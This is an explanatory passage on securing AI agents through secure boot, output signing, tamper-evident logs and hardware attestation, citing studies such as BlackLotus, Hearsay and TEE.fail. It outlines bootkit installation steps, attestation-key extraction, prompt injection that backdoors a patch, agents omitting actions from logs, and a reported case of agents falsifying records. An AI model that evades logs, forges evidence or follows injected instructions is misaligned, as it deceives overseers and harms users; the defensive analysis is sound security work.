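Binarly traces the first public report of AMI test keys in real products to 2016, eight years before the disclosure. About 10% of the firmware in its collection had the problem, according to *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025). By September 2024, people had uploaded 10,095 different firmware images to Binarly's free scanning service, and 791 of them, just under 8%, contained an untrusted key, according to *PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024). Those 791 included firmware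 for medical devices, cash machines and voting machines. The leaked key was the most common test key, appearing in 230 images. People who already suspected a problem may have been more likely to upload firmware, but the rate is close to the one in Binarly's own collection.

Disclosure seems to have worked, since Matrosov and Pagani found no affected devices among those released in early 2025. Manufacturers can also replace a Platform Key through a firmware update, though each owner has to install it.

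Leaked keys one level lower are much harder to fix. Intel Boot Guard verifies the firmware itself, using a hash of the manufacturer's key fused into the hardware. In 2023 a ransomware group published data stolen from the computer maker MSI, including four private Boot Guard keys that affected 116 devices. Matrosov and Pagani were still finding new firmware that relied on leaked Boot Guard keys in 2025, because neither an attacker nor the manufacturer can easily change the fused hash.

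### BlackLotus: an old loader with a valid signature

BlackLotus is a bootkit, malware that takes control before the operating system starts. Criminals had been selling it for $5,000 since at least October 2022. ESET's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit* (2023), the first public analysis of it, showed that it could run without a stolen key on fully updated Windows 11 machines with Secure Boot on.

It exploited a flaw in Windows boot programs that Microsoft had fixed in January 2022. The fix gave users a new loader, but the old one still had a valid signature and wasn't on the forbidden list, so BlackLotus brought its own copy:

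1. An installer with administrator rights copies the old Microsoft-signed boot programs to the disk. It turns off a Windows feature that blocks unsigned kernel code, suspends BitLocker disk encryption, and restarts the machine.
2. The firmware verifies the old loader's signature and runs it. The attacker's boot settings exploit the flaw to remove the Secure Boot policy from memory, so unapproved code can run.
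3. That code adds the attacker's own key to a list used by another Microsoft-signed program, called a shim, whose normal job is to start other loaders.
4. On every later start, the firmware accepts the shim and the shim accepts the bootkit, so the attacker doesn't need the flaw again.

BitLocker can tie the disk's key to the TPM's measured-boot registers, in which case a changed boot chain would bring up a recovery screen and alert the victim. The bootkit's installer therefore disables BitLocker first, as ESET describes. Microsoft's incident response team still found two added components listed in the measured-boot logs of infected machines. Investigators could spot them by comparing logs from successive starts. Measured boot had recorded a bootkit that Secure Boot let run, but the record helps only if somebody examines it.

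Revoking the old loaders was much harder than fixing them. NSA's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* warned administrators not to consider the threat fully remediated while Secure Boot still accepted vulnerable loaders. Microsoft first tried to block the vulnerable loaders individually. In April 2024 it switched to revoking the 2011 certificate used to sign all its earlier boot managers, according to Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023).

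That revocation was still off by default in August 2026, and Microsoft hadn't set a date for enforcing it. The caution is understandable, because once an administrator applies the revocation, nobody can undo it while Secure Boot remains on, even by reformatting the disk. Old recovery drives also stop working, and some firmware can't process the update. For later flaws, Microsoft has added a security version number to the boot manager, which won't run if its number is lower than the one stored in the firmware. The Update Framework gives downloads the same protection against rollback.

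Forbidden lists can also differ between sources. Matrosov and Pagani found that the copy on the UEFI Forum's website lacked entries that were in Microsoft's copy. For more than six months, any manufacturer using the Forum's copy left its machines open to a publicly known bypass.

### When the 2011 certificates expired

Microsoft's original Secure Boot certificates dated from 2011, and all three expired in 2026. *Windows Secure Boot UEFI Certificates Expiring June 2026* (Hicks, 2025, updated that November) lists the expiry dates as 24 June for the KEK certificate, 27 June for the certificate covering third-party boot software, and 19 October for the certificate covering Windows' own loader.

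A machine without the 2023 replacements still starts and installs ordinary Windows updates after the old certificates expire. But it can't receive fixes to the boot manager or new entries for the allowed and forbidden lists, including future revocations, so Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) describes it as "progressively less protected". Expiry doesn't revoke anything itself, so the old loaders that BlackLotus uses still run unless an administrator has applied the separate revocation.

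Most PCs received the new certificates automatically, but Notebookcheck reported on the day of the first expiry that some older motherboards needed a manual firmware update. In July Microsoft blocked the update on some Windows 11 PCs where it was failing, and some older devices may never be able to install it, according to *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked* (Collins, 2026). Owners who missed the deadline can still update using the same procedure, as a Microsoft employee confirmed in May. Microsoft has also published requirements for Secure Boot certificates that resist quantum computers, so another replacement is coming.

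### A server that runs agents

The BlackLotus bootkit needs administrator rights or physical access. A coding agent with administrator rights on the supplier's server already meets that requirement, and could misuse the server without touching the boot chain. Secure boot mainly helps against such an agent by making a takeover harder to maintain. The supplier can remove the agent's changes by restarting the server from a clean image, but only if secure boot has stopped the agent from installing a bootkit that would survive the restart.

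The chain holds only if the agent can't change the root. The private keys for the firmware's lists belong on a machine that the agent can't log in to, and so do the verifier and its reference values. The supplier also has to check what the root contains, because a server with a leaked test key in its root still reports that Secure Boot is on. NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) tells organisations to query their devices' configuration and compare it with what is normal.

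Reference values need revocation as much as boot loaders do. Suppose the supplier finds a flaw in its runtime that lets a prompt trigger arbitrary commands, and installs a fixed version. If the verifier still accepts the old measurement, an agent can reinstall the old runtime, restart the server and obtain a valid quote. The supplier therefore has to delete the old value as soon as the new runtime is in place. The same applies to a model found to have a backdoor. Microsoft's difficulties suggest practising such removals before an emergency, because operators put off revocations that might disable working machines.

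Even a flawless chain of measurements covers only what the server loaded. A prompt injection arrives as ordinary input and changes no measured file. An agent that exploits a memory flaw in the runtime can alter its behaviour without extending any register. Keylime can request a new quote every few seconds, but each one will be a signature over the same measurements taken before the attack.

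## Signing outputs as they are generated

Start-up measurements can identify the runtime and the model on the supplier's server, but they don't cover anything the model writes afterwards. If the bank finds a back door in a patch, the supplier can claim that somebody swapped the file in transit, and no attestation quote from the server will settle the dispute. Signing each output as it leaves the server would help settle it. How much the signature proves depends on whether the agent, the runtime around it, or a separate signing service holds the key.

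### The agent's own key

*AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) describes agents that control their own keys and have identities anchored in a shared ledger. The design was technically feasible, but problems arose when the language model alone managed the security procedures, which also became slower and more expensive.

Better engineering might fix that, but the signature would still prove little. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once, so no instance is unique without some tie to hardware. A signature from "the supplier's agent" therefore shows only that the signer could use the agent's key. The signer might be a copy of the agent, a thief, or the agent itself acting on a stranger's instructions.

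Stealing the key may also be easy. If it enters the model's context window (the text the model is currently reading), a prompt injection could get the model to reveal it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) treats the context window as the main attack surface and keeps every key out of it. Even if the key is safe, the agent chooses what to sign, so it could sign the patch but not the command it ran to copy the supplier's customer list.

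### Moving the key out of reach

The runtime is a better signer because it already handles the output bytes and can sign them without relying on the model. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) applies this idea to tool calls. When the model requests a call, the runtime executes it and signs a receipt containing hashes of the input and output. If a model's output reports a mailbox search that never happened, there is no receipt for it to cite. But the signature is an HMAC, which is created and checked with the same secret key, so anyone able to verify receipts could also forge them. Public-key signatures avoid this problem.

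A separate signing service keeps the key on another machine, possibly inside a hardware security module, which signs on request but never releases the key. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a gateway on a separate host authorises the agent's tool calls, and the agent's runtime holds no keys. An agent that takes over such a runtime can't copy a key for later use.

Whoever controls the runtime can still submit forged outputs, because the signing service can't tell whether the model produced the bytes it receives. But the service lets the supplier stop the forgeries by cutting off the runtime, and it gives the supplier a list of signing requests that the runtime can't edit. Running the signer inside protected hardware would further reduce the risk of forgery, but it would require trusting the chip's maker.

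### What the runtime signs

Liu and Yu published a detailed design for runtime signing in August 2026. It works as follows:

1. The runtime computes the SHA-256 digest of an output before releasing it.
2. It puts the digest in a record with the deployer's name, an identifier for the agent instance, creation and expiry times, and a random 128-bit nonce. The record also refers to its parent, the record of whoever delegated the task, and states how many delegations came before it.
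3. It arranges the fields in a fixed order and signs the whole record.
4. The consumer looks up the deployer in its own registry of known deployers. It confirms that the key is the registered one and that nobody has revoked it, then verifies the signature and the dates.
5. The consumer recomputes the digest from the bytes it received and rejects any nonce it has seen before.

The consumer can detect an altered patch by checking the digest. It can detect a replayed record by checking the expiry time, or by comparing the nonce with a stored list of those it has already accepted. Consumers don't share these lists, so two banks could still each accept the same record once.

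The record can be labelled as covering a session, a turn, a tool call or a number of tokens. But the prototype has no sequence numbers, so it can't detect if the pieces of a streamed answer have been reordered.

Liu and Yu set out what each component must do and what follows if it doesn't:

| Component | Assumption | What follows if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model | None: they may be hostile | The runtime signs harmful output, and the record attests to it |
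| Deployer runtime | Signs exactly the bytes it releases | The records no longer reflect the runtime's output |
| Signing key | Stays secret | A thief can sign as that deployer |
| Key registry | Admits only approved deployers | Attackers enrol themselves and look legitimate |
| Verifier | Enforces every rule | It can accept invalid evidence |
| Network | None: it may be hostile | Signatures and hashes reveal any change |

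In an open marketplace where anyone can register as a deployer, a valid signature shows only that somebody registered. Liu and Yu say their protocol doesn't protect such a market.

### Who asked for the work

The supplier's agent may pass part of a job to an agent at another company. Lotfi and Karim (2026) explain in *Securing Agentic AI* that the A2A protocol establishes identity only for each connection. An agent several steps down the chain can identify its caller, but not who started the task or which companies the task passed through. Liu and Yu's second layer supplies this history, and they compare three ways of building it.

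In a signed linked list, each record contains a hash of its parent record:

> prev_hash = SHA-256(parent record)

The child's deployer signs the result. If someone alters the parent record or removes a record from the middle of the chain, the hash in the next record no longer matches.

The Merkle variant replaces that hash with a Merkle root, a single digest that covers the whole history so far. The root is made by hashing records in pairs, then hashing the resulting digests in pairs until one remains. The variant's advantage is a short proof that a particular ancestor belongs to the chain, but this is of little use to a consumer who checks the entire chain.

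In the co-signed graph, both companies sign the same statement about the link between them:

> τ = (purpose label, SHA-256(parent record), child record with a blank signature list)

The signature list is blank because a signature can't cover itself. The purpose label stops anyone from reusing the signature in a different protocol. The child's deployer then signs the completed record, including both signatures on τ.

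All three designs detect edits to the chain as long as every key is safe. They differ when a child's key is stolen. Suppose the supplier sometimes delegates work to a contractor, and an attacker steals the contractor's key. The attacker wants the bank to believe that the supplier commissioned a malicious patch.

1. The attacker takes one of the supplier's genuine records, which isn't secret.
2. The attacker writes a new record containing the malicious patch's digest and names the supplier's record as its parent.
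3. The attacker computes the correct parent hash and signs with the contractor's key.

With the linked list, the bank finds a correct hash and a valid signature, so it accepts the claim. With the Merkle variant, the attacker recomputes the root and the bank accepts the claim too. Neither design requires the supplier's agreement. With the co-signed graph, the bank also checks for the supplier's signature on τ. An old signature from the supplier won't work, because τ includes the new patch's digest and nonce, so the attacker would need the supplier's key too.

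| Attack | Linked list | Merkle variant | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or transplant a record, with all keys safe | Verifier rejects | Verifier rejects | Verifier rejects |
| Use a stolen child key to claim a parent at another company | Verifier accepts | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
| Use a stolen key to rewrite a run of that company's own records | Verifier accepts | Verifier accepts | Verifier accepts |
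| Use both companies' keys to invent a link | Verifier accepts | Verifier accepts | Verifier accepts |

Liu and Yu prove that the attacker in the second row succeeds with negligible probability against the co-signed graph and with probability one against the other two designs. The proof assumes that the supplier signs only genuine delegations. If its signing service approves every request made under the contractor's name, the thief can get a signature by requesting one. The service therefore has to match each request to a task the supplier sent out. It also has to be online, because a refusal or a timeout stops the delegation.

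### What the signatures cost

On a laptop, checking the delegation history took an average of 24.3 microseconds per hop for the linked list, 72.7 for the Merkle variant and 499.2 for the co-signed graph. These times don't include checking the outputs.

Liu and Yu also timed a complete workflow in which one agent found a second through its Agent Card, and the second called a tool and wrote an answer with a small local model. Over 30 tasks per condition, the average was 770.8 milliseconds without signatures and 813.1 with the co-signed graph, an increase of 5.5%. Random variation was probably about as large as this increase, because the linked list averaged 826.2 milliseconds despite doing less work than the graph. The model accounted for most of the time.

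A third test used three Amazon Web Services (AWS) servers in separate availability zones. All 1,000 valid paths passed verification. Issuing the evidence took an average of 3.651 milliseconds, and verifying it took 5.015. The verifier rejected a replayed record, an unregistered parent and a revoked key.

The AWS times exclude encrypted connections, the model's own running time, and calls to a key management service. The last omission matters most because a supplier that moves its key to a separate service must wait for that service on every output. The laptop workflow also ran all the "companies" on one machine.

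Liu and Yu also tried 27,000 altered histories and records, and the verifier accepted none. This shows that the code enforces its own rules against a fixed list of attacks, but it gives little assurance against an agent looking for attacks that aren't on the list.

### A correctly signed back door

Suppose someone hides an instruction in a bug report, and the supplier's agent follows it and adds a back door to the patch. The runtime signs this patch like any other, and co-signing doesn't help if the supplier really delegated the work.

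The signature is useful after the damage is done. The bank can show which company released the patch, and investigators can trace the delegation back and look for other outputs from the same agent. They can also revoke one company's key without cutting off everyone else. But the person who planted the instruction never needed a key and doesn't appear in the chain, so the prospect of an investigation may not deter them. The standard fields in Liu and Yu's record don't identify the bug report or anything else the agent read, so investigators need the agent's log to find the cause.

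### Logs that the operator can edit

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on recording what agents do and distinguishes records that are only logged from those that are tamper-evident or attested. None of the descriptions of agent-tracing systems it covers established more than ordinary logging, so whoever operates the agent could edit, shorten or reorder the log. Ordinary logging is adequate for developers debugging their own agent but not for an outsider auditing it. Wang and colleagues relied on published descriptions and found works by following citations, so they may have missed better systems.

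The usual remedy is a hash chain. In *aiAuthZ*, each entry's hash covers its content, its sequence number and the previous entry's hash, so an edit in the middle breaks the chain. An administrator can still rewrite the whole log and recompute every hash. The rewrite is detectable only if the operator has already sent the latest hash somewhere the administrator can't change, such as a transparency log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise notes that an append-only log doesn't remove the need to trust the operator if the operator also runs it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured a median overhead of 8.3 milliseconds for checking actions before execution and keeping tamper-evident records, so the delay is no great obstacle.

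A hash chain can't reveal an event that never entered the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for such logs, explicitly leaves completeness out of its goals. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that this limit is unavoidable when the agent and its operator write all the records. For example, if an agent sends an unapproved email and omits it from the log, the log is identical to the one it would have produced by sending only the approved emails. Both logs verify, so no sound rule can establish from the log alone that a person approved every email.

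Regulation doesn't close this gap yet. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic logging, from December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Zhao notes that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A draft IETF standard on agent identity requires audit records to be tamper-evident, but this requirement doesn't detect omissions.

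### A second writer

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified the runtime of a coding agent called aider so that it omitted the model's reply from its log in 14 runs and added an invented sentence in 14 others. The runtime's own hash chain still verified in all 28 runs. None of the 16 agent frameworks they audited kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the runtime.

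Faulty logs also occur without an attacker. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several, the unmodified runtime rejected the reply without recording the reply or the rejection. This fault, or a similar one, affected 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Such a runtime could still sign its final outputs correctly, but its log would mislead anyone who used it to explain those outputs.

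Reading logs carefully is a poor substitute for having an independent record. Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% of the logs that researchers had altered and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. A majority vote of human readers identified 37% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals.

Dai and colleagues then added a second log outside the runtime's control, which recorded the runtime's traffic with the model and the programs it started. They compared the two logs, counting an event missing from the runtime's log as an omission and an event found only there as a fabrication or a rewrite. They fixed the comparison rules before the runs, and the method detected 64 of 66 alterations with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. It also caught a runtime that reported a failed test as passed, both to the model and in its own log, because the second log had recorded the test program's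 exit code.

The comparison works only if the agent can't reach the second log. Dai and colleagues enforced this by routing all network traffic through the logging proxy, but they tested agents on short coding tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, found small-scale falsification by the agents in roughly 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

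Another assumption is that the operator is honest, since the operator runs both logs. The model provider's copies offer a partial check. Dai and colleagues retrieved 708 of these copies, and all matched the second log byte for byte.

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes moving the signature outside the operator's control. Each service that an agent calls would sign a receipt with its own key, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a transparency log. Neither the agent nor its operator could forge a receipt from the bank's payment service without that service's key. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds in tests, not counting the time to submit it to a public log.

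Services have little reason to issue these receipts, and Figuera reported that none had adopted the scheme by May 2026. The log's operator could also withhold some receipts while returning others that verify. An agent that does all its damage inside the supplier's server, without calling an outside service, wouldn't generate any receipts.

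## Hardware attestation of inference

An agent with administrator rights on the supplier's server can normally read the runtime's memory, copy its key and change its code while it runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. The processor isolates a program's memory from everything else on the machine, including the operating system, and signs a statement, called a quote, that identifies the code it loaded there. The bank can check the quote without trusting the server's administrators.

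Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected single programs, known as enclaves. Two newer designs, Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, so the supplier can run ordinary AI software inside one without rewriting it. The host software still starts the virtual machine, carries its network traffic and can shut the machine down at any time, but it isn't supposed to be able to read or change the machine's memory.

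### How a chip attests to an answer

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set out the general procedure:

1. The TEE loads a program and records a measurement m of its code.
2. The program receives an input x and produces a response r.
3. The program computes d = Hash(x, r) and passes d to the TEE's attestation service.
4. The service signs a document containing m and d, using a key whose certificates lead back to the chip's manufacturer or the cloud provider.
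5. The consumer verifies the signature, compares m with the measurement of the published code, and recomputes d from x and r.

The attestation service would sign any value of d, just as a TPM signs any digest it receives, but m identifies the program that supplied d. If the bank can read that program's source code and see that it always hashes the real input and response, it has good reason to trust d. The claim "this program produced r from x" then no longer depends on the host's administrator, but it still depends on the chip and its maker, the program's code, and the bank's own verifier and reference value.

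TDX splits the signing between two components, as Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) explain in *PAL\*M*. The processor produces a report with the measurements and d, and seals it with a code that only the same chip can check. The host carries this report to a quoting enclave, which checks the seal and signs a quote that outsiders can verify. If the host alters the report, the check fails. The quote also includes a version number for each security-critical component, according to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026). The bank can therefore reject a machine that lacks recent fixes.

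### Adding the graphics processor

Most of a large model's computation runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which an attestation quote from the main processor doesn't cover by itself. NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre GPUs therefore have a confidential mode, in which the protected virtual machine and the GPU agree on session keys and encrypt the traffic between them. The GPU also signs a report of its firmware and configuration.

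The bank has to verify both reports and confirm that they describe the same machine. In PAL\*M, the program in the virtual machine includes the GPU's report among the measurements it puts in the quote, so the bank can detect a missing or ordinary GPU. The bank now relies on hardware from two manufacturers, and a failure in either one's hardware would invalidate its conclusion.

### Receipts signed inside the TEE

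A server doesn't need to request a new quote for every answer. When the program starts, it creates a signing key inside the TEE and puts the public half in one quote. It then signs each answer with the private half. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), an internet draft from July, proposes a standard format for these signed answers. Each receipt covers one request to one model. A valid signature proves only that the program wrote everything in the receipt, and a consumer can check some fields more fully than others.

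| Field | How the consumer can check it |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the request and response | Recompute them from the bytes sent and received |
| Hash of the model | Compare it with a known value, such as one from the developer's signed manifest |
| Measurements and hash of the quote | Obtain the quote, verify it and compare the values |
| Time, sequence number, "production" label | No independent check |

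A matching model hash shows that the program named the right files, but the bank has to examine the program's loading code to conclude that the program ran them.

The draft also warns about verifiers that skip steps. If a verifier doesn't check that the signing key appears in the quote, an attacker can copy the measurements from a genuine quote into a receipt signed with another key. On TDX, the registers that identify the application are optional in the receipt, so a server could leave them out and still pass a careless check. The bank must require the registers it needs, and it must also reject a TEE running in debug mode.

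As with measured boot, the quote typically dates from when the program started, so someone who later exploits a flaw to take over the program can use its key to sign false receipts. The current draft also covers only the main processor and forbids presenting a receipt as evidence that the GPU was in confidential mode.

### Attesting to how a model was made

PAL\*M extends the same method from answers to training, fine-tuning, evaluation and quantization. The protected program hashes the inputs and outputs of an operation and puts the hashes in a quote along with the operation's name. The quote supports a claim such as "this file is the result of quantizing those weights" without revealing the weights.

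Hardware attestation would help with the quantized files that Liu and Tsai struggled to reproduce. A third party could quantize a model inside a TEE and publish the quote, so the supplier wouldn't need to repeat the process. Making the proof added about 39 seconds to a 774-second job for Llama-3.1-8B.

Training data is harder to measure because it may not fit in protected memory. If the data stays on an ordinary disk, the host could change a record after the program hashes the dataset but before training uses it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as training reads it. Training reads records in random order, so the extend rule used in measured boot would give a different result every time. PAL\*M uses a hash that ignores order:

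> dataset hash = h(d₁‖1) × h(d₂‖2) × … × h(dₙ‖n) mod q

Here dᵢ is record i, h is a hash function and q is a large prime. The product is the same in any order. Joining each record to its index lets the verifier detect a host that returns record 7 when the program requested record 4. Training a small model this way took 425 minutes, compared with 401 without the proof.

A developer using such a system couldn't train on one dataset and attest to another. This improves on CoSAI's suggestion of signed claims about training data, which depend on the developer's honesty. The system still wouldn't expose poisoned documents in the dataset the developer used.

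Proofs of individual answers are slow to produce. Proving the answer to a single prompt to Llama-3.1-8B raised the total time from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, mostly because the program hashed all 15 gigabytes of the model. For a session of 50 prompts, the time rose from 227 to 256 seconds. Across three models, the proof accounted for 46–66% of the total time for a single prompt and 4–11% for a session. Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols. Their security proof assumes that the hardware works as specified and excludes physical attacks.

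### A client that checks before it sends

A quote protects nobody if the consumer doesn't verify it. Apple made verification compulsory in the service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the original design, which ran only on servers with Apple's own chips:

1. Apple records the measurements of every software release in a transparency log.
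2. Each server attests to the software it is running.
3. The user's device compares the attested measurements with the log. It encrypts the request so that only servers with a match can decrypt it.

A server running software that isn't in the log may receive the request but can't read it. Apple also can't secretly send one user's requests to a special version of the software, because the device would reject any unlogged version. Outsiders can inspect the software images, but Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish them. A harmful release could therefore handle requests for weeks before anyone outside Apple examined it.

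The servers have no remote shell or general-purpose logging, so an intruder has fewer tools. To guard against physical tampering, Apple photographs the components at high resolution during manufacturing, seals each server with a tamper switch, and inspects it again at the data centre. An outside relay hides the user's IP address, and the user's device encrypts each request for only a small set of servers. These measures make it hard for an attacker who breaks into one server to direct a chosen person's requests to it.

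The design is meant to protect privacy and doesn't establish that an answer is correct. The user also relies on Apple for the chip, the server software, the client and the log. Ernst & Young audited one part of this, Apple's controls over preparing the servers, for the period from May 2025 to April 2026 (Apple's *SOC 3*, 2026).

In June 2026 Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it uses Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that the GPUs are from the Blackwell generation and that the host software is open source. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the fleet. Any component that could leak user data must have its software attested through at least two independent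 vendors, so one vendor's stolen key shouldn't be enough to deceive the client. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer preview.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

Jin and colleagues used a TEE to support a narrower claim. Developers often advertise a guardrail, a filter that checks an agent's messages or tool calls, but users can't see whether a remote agent has one. Publishing the whole agent would let users check, but it would also reveal the developer's private instructions.

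Proof-of-Guardrail puts the guardrail in an open-source wrapper program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The TEE measures the wrapper, which then loads the private agent as secret input. Everything the agent receives or sends passes through the wrapper. When a user asks for proof, the TEE signs the wrapper's measurement along with a hash of the input and the response. The user learns which guardrail handled the response but nothing about the agent's instructions.

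The prototype ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, as a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram. It used AWS Nitro Enclaves, where Amazon's own virtualization software provides the isolation and Amazon is the trust anchor. The researchers simulated three attacks:

| Attack | Why verification failed | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Change a line of the guardrail's code | Measurement didn't match | 10 of 10 |
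| Change a random byte of the attestation | Signature was invalid | 100 of 100 |
| Change the response shown to the user | Hash didn't match | 100 of 100 |

These tests confirm that the implementation performs its basic checks. They don't include an attempt to break into the TEE or exploit a flaw in the wrapper.

The protected version of the agent took 25–38% longer to run the guardrails and generate responses, because of extra encryption and network proxies. These percentages are rough because response times varied widely between requests. Creating an attestation added about 98 milliseconds, and verifying one took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the $0.0104 server that could run the agent without protection, mostly because a Nitro enclave has to hold its entire operating system and software in memory.

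One of the two guardrails was Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On a set of real chatbot conversations, it caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 59% of what it flagged was unsafe. The F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.56. A user could therefore hold a valid proof for an unsafe answer if the guardrail ran but missed the problem.

A dishonest developer can make this worse by testing messages against the guardrail in private until one gets through, since the guardrail's code is public. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that defeats its guardrail and then presents a valid proof alongside false advice. They warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

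Even the claim that the guardrail ran depends on trusting an outside service, because the prototype called Llama Guard through one. The agent's main model, GPT-5.1, also ran outside the TEE. The attestation shows that the wrapper was programmed to call these services, but it can't show which model a service actually ran.

### What the encryption costs

The guardrail figures come from a small server without a GPU. The PAL\*M figures come from a machine that already had TDX on, so they exclude TDX's own overhead. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured that overhead by running the same work with protection on and off on a machine with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Their company, Confidential.ai, develops attestation software.

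| Work | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, patched software | Under 1% |
| Inference with a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Inference on one GPU, unmodified software | 35–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The GPU does arithmetic at nearly full speed, but encrypting communication causes delays. Each instruction the main processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, and producing one step of text can require nearly 200 instructions. In a synthetic test, sending them separately made each step take 2.4 times as long as it did without protection. Recording the whole step and sending it as a single unit reduced the slowdown to 4%. Traffic between GPUs also has to be encrypted, which explains most of the slowdown in training.

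A supplier that configures its software well can thus protect inference with very little overhead. The study did not measure how long attestation takes or how long the protected machine takes to start.

### TEE.fail: reading the key from the memory bus

All these designs assume that nobody can extract the chip's attestation key. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted one from a fully updated Intel server using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such an attack at around $170,000.

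The weakness is in how the processor encrypts memory. Intel's older desktop chips used a stronger scheme but could protect only 512 megabytes. To protect up to a terabyte, the server chips use deterministic encryption: writing the same data to the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. Someone watching the memory can't read the data directly but can tell when a value repeats. The attack exploits this as follows:

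1. The attacker fits an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its socket. A second-hand logic analyser records the traffic.
2. The attacker modifies the operating system to place the enclave's data on the watched module, and pauses the enclave at chosen moments.
3. The enclave signs something. For each signature it picks a secret one-time number k, and looks up values in a table according to the digits of k.
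4. The attacker matches the encrypted bytes of each lookup with the encrypted table entries, and so recovers k.

The one-time number is enough to reveal the private key. In the signature scheme Intel uses, a signature consists of two public numbers, r and s. They satisfy s = k⁻¹(z + rd) mod n, where z is the hash of the message, d is the private key and n is a public constant. Anyone who knows k can rearrange this:

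> d = r⁻¹(sk − z) mod n

Chuang and colleagues recovered the machine's Provisioning Certification Key, which Intel's system uses to certify the keys that sign quotes. With it, they could certify their own signing key and forge a quote for any software on any computer. Intel's verification process gave the forgeries its highest rating, "UpToDate".

They then presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from one computer as though it belonged to another. The combined check passed even though the AI workload ran without TEE protection. The GPU's own key was still safe, but because the Intel quote was forged, there was no valid evidence connecting that GPU to the machine running the workload.

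AMD's processors were also vulnerable. Its newest server chips hide encrypted memory from malicious host software, but that doesn't stop someone from watching the memory bus. The researchers recovered a signing key from a program inside a protected AMD virtual machine.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that Intel's products are still not designed to resist physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states the same about AMD's products and announces no plans for a fix. Intel also told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption of existing chips with an update.

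The manufacturers expect the data centre to guard its machines, which is reasonable when the customer trusts the data centre. But many services use TEEs so that customers needn't trust the operator. If the supplier keeps its servers in its own office, an attestation quote gives the bank little protection against a dishonest supplier.

### Finding out who holds the machine

A standard TDX quote identifies the chip and the software but not the building they are in. The bank could fill this gap by requiring evidence that the machine is in a secure data centre, or by accepting quotes only from a list of known processors. An attacker could still extract a key from a server at home, but that server wouldn't be on the list.

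*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) suggests building such lists from the unique identifier in each Intel processor. It also notes that manufacturers and cloud providers all implement attestation differently, which makes verification hard. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at a company that builds on TEEs, compares what was available in 2026:

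- Amazon's and Microsoft's attestations already include the operator's signature, which ties the virtual machine to their data centres.
- Google's TDX machines lacked such a signature, although Google was reportedly working on one.
- Intel had published a format called Platform Ownership Endorsement, with which any hosting company could sign for its own processors, but hadn't released the tools.
- Proof of Cloud, an alliance of TEE users, relied on people confirming in person where a machine was. It had no searchable public register yet.

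Each remedy requires also trusting the data centre's operator or a witness. That extra trust is reasonable if the attacker is a stranger with a home laboratory, but the remedies don't stop an insider at an approved data centre from extracting a key from a listed processor. According to the essay, the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes.

### An agent in control of the host

A TEE is a substantial defence against an agent that has only software access. Even with full control of the host, the agent can't copy the runtime's key or replace the runtime unnoticed unless it finds a flaw in the TEE or in the measured code. A remote agent can't carry out a physical attack itself, such as fitting a circuit board to a memory module, though it might persuade or pay someone who can.

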